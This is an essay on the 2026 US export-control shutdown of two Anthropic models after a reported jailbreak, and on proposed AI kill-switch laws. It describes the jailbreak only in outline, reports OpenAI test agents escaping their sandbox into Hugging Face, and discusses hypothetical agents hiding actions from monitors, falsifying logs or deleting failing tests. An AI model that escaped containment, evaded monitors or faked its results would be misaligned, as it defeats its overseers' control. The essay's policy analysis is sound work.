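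A copy of an AI model works equally well however many other people use it, whereas Tornado Cash became weaker as it lost users. The drop of about 70 percent in Tornado Cash transactions is therefore a poor guide to how many people would give up a banned model.

Maldonado also argues that before restricting a hosted model, the government should show that open-weight or foreign models do not already offer the same dangerous capability, since otherwise users will switch to a model that US authorities cannot turn off. This is a sensible question to ask, but it is too strict as a requirement. If the open-weight alternative runs only on costly servers, and most hosts would obey an order to drop it, closing the hosted model could still keep the capability from many people who would misuse it.

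## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the evening of 12 June 2026, a few hours after the US Commerce Department wrote that no foreign national could use either model without a licence. Anthropic could do this alone, whereas nobody can switch off Tornado Cash's pools. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It lifted the controls 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether they were lawful.

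### From launch to letter

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 did not have those classifiers, and only a small group of customers could use it, as Amazon's cloud division announced that day (AWS, 2026). They used it through Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest models to find and fix software flaws.

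Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

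S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told Congress that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Both accounts may be true, since a call can prompt an evaluation. But if Amazon's warning prompted this one, officials had about a day to carry it out.

The two sides disagree about Friday morning. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 pm Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

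The "90 minutes" in many accounts of the case comes from that call. Some accounts wrongly attach the deadline to the letter, which arrived more than four hours after the call. One of these is *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers. Both models were still running when the deadline passed at 2:30 pm, so Anthropic also took longer than 90 minutes to comply.

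No written order accompanied the phone call, and Anthropic treated it as a demand it could refuse. Anthropic did not refuse the letter, which threatened criminal and civil penalties.

### How long it took

The times below are Eastern and come from Anthropic, Axios and four other pages. IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) and *Netlify incident* (2026) are from services that copy companies' status notices. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) is from Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy.

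| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials demand by phone that both models go offline within 90 minutes | Axios |
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the letter | Anthropic |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension | IsDown |
| 9:26 pm | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions | Pingoru |
| About 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | Axios |
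| 13 June, 4:25 am | Netlify, which resells access, reports that requests to Fable 5 are failing | Pingoru |
| 1 July, 2:50 am | A test finds Fable 5 working again on Amazon's cloud | Classmethod |

Carrying out the order therefore took between about three and a half hours, if the models were off when Anthropic announced the suspension, and a little over four and a half hours. The sources do not allow a more exact figure, because a status notice records when a company informed its customers, and the last server may have stopped responding before or after that.

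Even the lower figure probably overstates how long engineers needed to switch off the models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others at the company were still talking to officials after they learned that the controls were coming, and someone had to read the letter and decide what it required.

Commerce addressed the letter to Anthropic, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 on their clouds. In its notice, Amazon attributed the shutdown on its cloud to a request from Anthropic. Commerce could reach the cloud companies through Anthropic because Anthropic was willing to pass the order on. If it had refused, officials might have had to write to each cloud company, and those companies would have had to decide whether the order bound them.

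On the afternoon of 15 June, AWS reported that both models were still unavailable everywhere and closed the incident (Pingoru, 2026). When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to restore the cloud services "as quickly as possible". The Classmethod test shows that Amazon's service was working within hours, and Google and Microsoft customers regained access soon afterwards.

### Blocking by nationality

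The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, such as a French engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa. Only citizens and permanent residents inside the United States could still lawfully use the models without a licence.

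Anthropic could have blocked foreign countries by IP address, as OpenAI blocked Italy in 2023, but that would have missed foreign nationals inside the United States. Payment cards would not identify them either, since foreign residents have American bank accounts. Many requests also come from business customers' software, and Anthropic may not know who typed the question.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company shut everyone out because the order took effect immediately and it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". With a few weeks' notice, it could have asked users for documents and kept serving those it had checked. During the suspension, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, "presumably in an effort to comply", according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). *AI Company Anthropic Suspends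 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised other AI companies to consider whether they need nationality checks too. A company that required passports to use its chatbot would lose some users and would hold a sensitive database that could be a target for theft.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

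Every American who used Fable 5 lost access too, which officials had asked for by phone that afternoon. Export law does not normally let Commerce stop an American from using an American product at home. But the letter set a condition that Anthropic could not meet that evening, and this led to a shutdown that Commerce probably could not have ordered directly.

### The legal theory

US export controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations, usually controlling items by adding them to a public list. It can instead privately send a company an "is informed" letter. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the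 Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

The procedure is fast partly because fewer agencies have to agree. Kessler told Congress that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, do not have to formally approve such a letter.

The letter to Anthropic cited two provisions, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains:

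- **50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)** lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- **15 CFR § 744.22(b)** lets BIS require a licence for any item under the export rules when there is an unacceptable risk that it will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that there was a risk of Fable and Mythos being diverted to foreign military intelligence services, according to a Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter did not explain what those services would do with the models.

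Applying these provisions to a hosted model requires three things. The export rules have to cover the model. Letting a person use it over the internet has to count as exporting it or "releasing" it to that person. And a release to a foreign national inside the United States has to count as an export to that person's home country.

The last step, known as the deemed-export rule, is well established. If a company in Texas shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer in its own office, the law treats that as exporting the designs to China.

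The first step is easiest to defend for the model's weights, which Rozenshtein calls "the actual technology item itself". A control on weights would cover foreign employees who can open the files, but a customer who types a question into Fable 5 never receives those files.

Commerce therefore had to rely on the second step and say that answering a prompt releases the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that it could base this argument on distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies extract its models' abilities this way. If enough answers amount to a copy of the model, providing them could be a way of handing over the technology.

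Rozenshtein offers a different theory, that a chatbot's answers are the export. The rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. A chatbot's explanation of how to build such software might then be technology, just as an engineer's would be. Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein concluded that the order had at least a plausible legal framework.

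### Objections to the theory

The main objection is that Commerce had long taken the opposite view of cloud services. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the user does not receive the technology or source code. Companies have since relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

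The rules pose another problem for the distillation argument. They exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that if this possibility does not make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answer one. The comparison is good but imperfect, since distillation may be a more practical way to copy an ability than reverse engineering.

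Congress also seemed to think that Commerce lacked this power. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, but the bill had not become law when the letter went out. The bill is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because legislators sometimes act to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

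Rozenshtein's theory about answers avoids the problem of release, since the user receives the answer. But the letter imposed a licence requirement on the two models without mentioning particular outputs or identifying any controlled item that those outputs would help someone build. Justifying a ban on all foreign use would also require arguing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones.

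The order was also much broader than the provision it cited. Section 744.22 concerns the military intelligence services of certain countries, but the letter also covered users in Britain and Canada. A ban limited to China and Russia would have fitted the provision better, but it would have changed little, at least for China, where Anthropic already prohibited access.

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick about the other provision. They pointed out in their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) that section 4817(b)(2) requires consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology for control. They asked whether Commerce had taken these steps and, if not, why it thought it could skip them. In July Kessler explained why the order needed no licence-style review, which is a somewhat different question.

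Free speech law may be another obstacle. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that courts have treated published computer code as protected speech, and that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The export rules also exempt software that is already widely available to the public, but Anthropic would have had some difficulty using that exemption because people could use Fable 5 without being able to download it.

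Sanctions law would not clearly have been a better basis for the order, because it had a different gap. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but such sanctions usually rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That act bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers may well qualify.

The best argument for the order is that a government cannot take back a dangerous ability once other countries have copied it, so waiting for a perfect legal basis may mean acting too late. That is a good reason for Congress to create an emergency power, but a much weaker reason to think the 2018 act already contained one. On the question of release, the objections seem stronger.

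### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, gave the administration's side in a post on 13 June. He said a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had shown how to bypass the safeguards that separated Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Officials asked Amodei to fix this or withdraw the model. Amodei declined, and the government "reluctantly" issued the order (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026).

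Sacks also argued that Anthropic was being inconsistent, because it had warned for months that Mythos was too dangerous for general release and was now calling a gap in the safeguards minor. This argument has some force. Anthropic had told the public that Fable 5 was safe to sell because of its safeguards, so officials had reason to worry when a respected company reported getting around them.

Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic repeated the exercise and found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the demonstration. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

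Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

The comparison with other models is useful but inconclusive, because confirming a flaw is easier than finding it unaided in a large program, and a weaker model may manage only the first. Anthropic also concedes that its classifiers should have blocked the behaviour. It had set them to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error, and says that the jailbreak let through only requests within this margin. If that is right, the finding shows a fault in the outermost safeguard but is little evidence about the ones behind it.

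The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which lacked the classifiers that Amazon had got around and was available only to selected organisations. The concern there was more likely which organisations had access. The administration had approved a list of 111 for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. One was a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had promptly cut off a telecom company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before Fable 5 came out.

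The news site Semafor, citing one unnamed person, reported that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Some observers saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that reading by celebrating the order. Sacks denied any connection. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. If tests supported that claim, it would be a legitimate reason to single out one company.

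Joseph Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes the underlying disagreement as one between two approaches to restricting models. The first, on which Anthropic's defence depends, restricts a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. The second restricts any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability, even if other tools offer the same ability. It is easier to administer and allows earlier action, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. The government did not say which approach it was following.

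On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about this particular jailbreak. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, Commerce's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order. But almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from people it consulted. The government had published no assessment by the time it lifted the controls, so outsiders could not check whether it knew of a more serious problem.

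### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and already had two lawsuits against the government over the Pentagon's designation. In one of those, the appeals court had taken four weeks just to refuse a stay, and negotiation proved faster.

A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The American company had employees in Canada and had built its legal software on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked the federal district court in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion said it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order exceeded both the export-control statute and the emergency powers act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that Fable's answers were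 informational materials.

That last argument was harder to make because the protection for informational materials is in the emergency powers act, and the letter relied on the 2018 act. The claim that answering a prompt is not an export was stronger. The 2018 act exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary rules for challenging agencies, so challengers are left mainly with arguments like this one, that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

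Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge decided these questions. The Rojadirecta case ended in much the same way. An order that lasts 18 days will usually be over before a court reaches the merits, so Commerce could use the same theory again without a ruling for or against it.

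### What changed before the restart

The Commerce Department first relaxed the order on 26 June. In a letter to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list. The list named more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The exemption covered these organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own.

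Fable 5 stayed off, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the models, since it could vet 100 organisations but not the general public. The exemption for foreign employees also meant that Anthropic only had to check which organisation a request came from, not the user's nationality.

On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic had not changed the model itself. Jerilyn Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, told customers of the reseller Vercel that only the safety classifiers had changed.

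Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

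Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. He did not specify in the letter what change would be enough. The law firm Spencer Fane pointed out that he also did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal if he reimposed the requirement. The firm had represented Legion and was not neutral, but its criticism is fair.

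The four members of Congress had asked to be told by 26 June what the criteria were for lifting the order. During the talks, a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that a solution might simply require that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy", according to an Axios report that the programmer Simon Willison quoted. A company cannot test its model against that standard, whereas the owner of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant had a technical checklist to complete.

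The government published no standard for when a jailbreak justifies a shutdown. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, published the outline of one for rating how serious a jailbreak is. It has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack;
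- how easily other people can find or obtain it.

If Anthropic's account of the evidence is right, the Amazon finding would score low on at least the first of these. That may be fair, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in the scale because the government had just switched off its models. The outline also doesn't give a score at which a government should step in. Anthropic intended it mainly to guide how developers respond.

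The Anthropic order may have affected other companies more than any published standard would have. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system in which developers show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly stated that it did not create mandatory licensing. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. When a member of Congress asked in July how officials could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

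## Laws and bills that would authorise an AI shutdown order

The Commerce Department relied on export law in June 2026 because Congress had never decided who may order an AI model switched off. By early December, several members of Congress had proposed laws that would settle the question, but none had been enacted. The European Union already has a law that does so and has been able to enforce it since August. California's governor wanted a similar power for the state.

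### SB 1047 and the "full shutdown"

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, nearly became law in 2024. It would have required developers to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model, but it would not have given any official direct power to order a shutdown.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it would curtail innovation, CalMatters reported. A lighter successor, SB 53, became law in 2025. According to a California State Assembly analysis from that July, the bill addressed shutdown only through a disclosure requirement and did not make developers keep the technical ability to shut a model down.

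### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require companies to have an off switch and let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, order them to use it.

The bill covers a company that meets three conditions:

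- it operates an AI system, or a product built on one, whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices;
- it offers the system to others, for example as a hosted service;
- it and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Read literally, the third condition can exclude new models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, so Anthropic would not have been covered for it. A court might instead count revenue from all of a company's large models. CISA could also fix the problem, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year. But the same power would let CISA cover much smaller companies without a vote in Congress.

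Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, end all user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

An emergency order would go like this:

1. The Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
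2. The Secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
3. The company preserves the weights and the records of what the system did, tells users where practicable, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
4. CISA checks this through an audit, remote data, an inspection on site or another forensic review.
5. The company may petition the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary has not decided within five days of the petition, the petition fails.
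6. The company may ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, within 60 days of receiving it.

The fourth step improves on the June 2026 order because it would let officials check whether the developer's own staff were still using the model.

Other parts of the bill are weaker. It sets no deadline for the shutdown itself, no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one. A company has 15 days to report a covered incident, which is slow for an event meant to trigger an emergency power. The bill also excuses a violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovery. A company whose off switch failed could try to use that exception while its model kept running.

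After a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the act's general rules and up to $20 million a day for breaking its rules on emergency orders. The higher fine is $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from a model might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to obey the order. The Secretary's better remedy is to refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to enforce the order. A company that defied the court could be held in contempt.

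### Whether the Hugging Face break-in would have qualified

The Secretary could act only after one of four things had happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
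- the system escaped control, which the bill defines as pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, presents the break-in as one of two recent incidents that the bill addresses, but the bill's text fits the incident poorly. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* reports that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause.

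OpenAI was running an internal test of the agents' hacking ability and had reduced their safeguards for it. The agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in an internal server, got out of the test environment and reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

OpenAI could therefore argue that the break-in happened during structured testing, which the bill excludes. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment. This is a good reply on red-teaming, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the evaluation was arguably still under way.

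If the government won that argument, it would still have to show that one of the four incidents had occurred. Nobody died, and Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models. Loss of control fits best, since the agents got around the controls meant to isolate them. There would also be a dispute over whether the bill covers the models, because it applies only to systems that a company offers to third parties, and Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* notes that one of the models had not yet been released.

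An order over the break-in would have been possible but easy to challenge. Congress could remove most of the doubt by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment. Covering only systems offered to third parties is harder to defend, because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before selling it.

The other incident Lieu's office cited was the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for which it said the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". The department would probably have needed the export law even if the bill had been in force. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, but nobody had reported deaths or damage from it, and a jailbroken model does what its user wants rather than pursuing a goal of its own.

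The definition is otherwise very broad. It covers hiding even a trivial action from a monitor. A coding agent that quietly deleted a failing test to make its work look finished might qualify. The order would have to be proportionate, so the Secretary could not lawfully shut down a model over that alone, but could still intervene.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), describes a hypothetical case in which the bill might apply to nobody. A mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, retrains it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented space in a data centre. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and gives the firm false logs. The model's developer has no operational control over this version, the firm probably earns less than $500 million from it, and the data centre's owner only rents out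 the space.

### Proposals from the autumn of 2026

In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. The draft would let a judge in Washington halt a frontier model, but only for an imminent and catastrophic risk, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

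Anthropic's draft sets a higher threshold of harm than the Kill Switch Act, but it would allow the government to act before anyone was hurt. Under the draft, independent evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay these evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Anthropic has an interest in a high threshold because, if its account of the jailbreak is right, the June order would not have met the draft's threshold.

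On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It includes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. This would cover internal use, which the Kill Switch Act does not.

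*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE draft with two other bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before release, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model but would lack most of the testing system meant to show when to do so.

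A power to block a model's release does not necessarily include a power to stop a model already in use, so a final text should provide for both. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### California's November 2026 report

Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, released recommendations on 18 November that included giving the state power to order an immediate shutdown. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), a state agency prepared them with outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study.

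The state could order a shutdown when it had a credible reason to expect an imminent catastrophe. The order would take effect at once and stay in force while a court reviewed it. Companies would need several layers of controls rather than one switch, and outside auditors would check those controls. The report also gives internet and power companies a role, which matters when the developer cannot stop the system, as in the Brown University case.

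California's proposal would also require companies to report most safety incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* correctly objects that neither California's "emergency" nor the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" can be measured. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed Peach Bottom under a standard that was no more measurable ("reasonable assurance" of safe operation), but it had inspectors, rules for operators and decades of experience to give those words a meaning. California would start without them, so a list of examples in the statute would help.

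The recommendations have no legal force. The governor-elect has promised to work on them with the legislature from January.

In the same week, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public. Newsweek's account mentions no request for an injunction. California's unfair competition law allows the attorney general to seek one, but it would more likely require OpenAI to use better safeguards in future tests than to shut down a model.

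### Article 93 of the EU's AI Act

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The request is in effect an order, because the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for not complying.

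The process can begin with an alert from a panel of independent scientists that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission's AI Office can then demand documents and evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. It may also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the most powerful models offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

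A provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

Oddly, the article lets the Commission require measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but lets it have a model withdrawn wherever this is "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably insist on strong evidence for withdrawal too, since it is the harsher measure and EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately.

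These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, a year after the first duties on model providers took effect. They concern the EU market, so a developer could comply by blocking European users, as OpenAI did in Italy, and continue to serve everyone else.

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would let ministers give directions to operators of essential services, including large data centres, when national security is at risk. The bill is intended to address cyberattacks, but ministers could also use this power to order an AI shutdown.

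### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who decides | Trigger | Review | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | a "covered incident" has occurred | afterwards, by the Secretary and an appeals court | introduced in the House |
| Anthropic's draft | a judge in Washington | imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | a judge decides at the outset | circulating in Congress |
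| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | "serious and immediate danger" | sponsors promise "due process" | discussion draft |
| California's report | the state | credible reason to expect an imminent catastrophe | afterwards, by a court | recommendation |
| AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | "necessary and appropriate" | provider normally heard first; EU courts afterwards | enforceable since August |

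### What an order needs in law

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. The choice of official is indeed only one of six things that a statute should settle:

1. **A named decision-maker.** One official should have the power, with a deputy who can act at night. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consult two other officials first, which could cost hours, so a statute should let the Secretary consult them afterwards if there is no time.
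2. **A trigger that covers danger as well as damage.** An official who has to wait for ten deaths has waited too long. The trigger should also apply wherever the danger arises, including in a test or in a developer's internal work.
3. **A standard of evidence.** Under the Kill Switch Act the Secretary simply "determines" that an incident has occurred. California's law on phone shutdowns requires probable cause, which a judge can check. Maldonado proposes a standard system for rating jailbreaks, like the existing one for software flaws, so that "severe risk" has the same meaning for everyone.
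4. **Addressees beyond the developer.** The order should be able to bind cloud companies, data centre owners and network operators if the developer can't or won't act. It should also protect them from lawsuits by the customers they cut off. California's phone law gives carriers that protection, but the Kill Switch Act gives it to nobody.
5. **Quick review by a judge.** The government should have to go to court within a day or two and justify the order, which should lapse unless the judge extends it.
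6. **Conditions for restarting.** The order should state in writing what the company has to fix and who will check it. Anthropic had no such list in June 2026 and had to negotiate one.

A statute should also favour the mildest measure that works. Maldonado argues that in June the government should have given Anthropic the details in confidence, allowed it a fixed period to repair its safeguards, and escalated only if the repair failed. This would suit most jailbreaks, but the official must be able to skip the repair period if, for example, a model is already breaking into hospital computer systems.

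### Free speech

An AI company would probably argue that an order to stop its chatbot is a prior restraint. US courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, federal judge Anne Conway in Florida declined to hold that it was. Even if the output isn't speech, users have their own free speech rights, and many use chatbots to write and find information.

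The U.S. Supreme Court considered the shutdown of a large online service in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to about 170 million American users. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but upheld the statute, because its main purpose was to keep users' data from the Chinese government and did not depend on what people posted.

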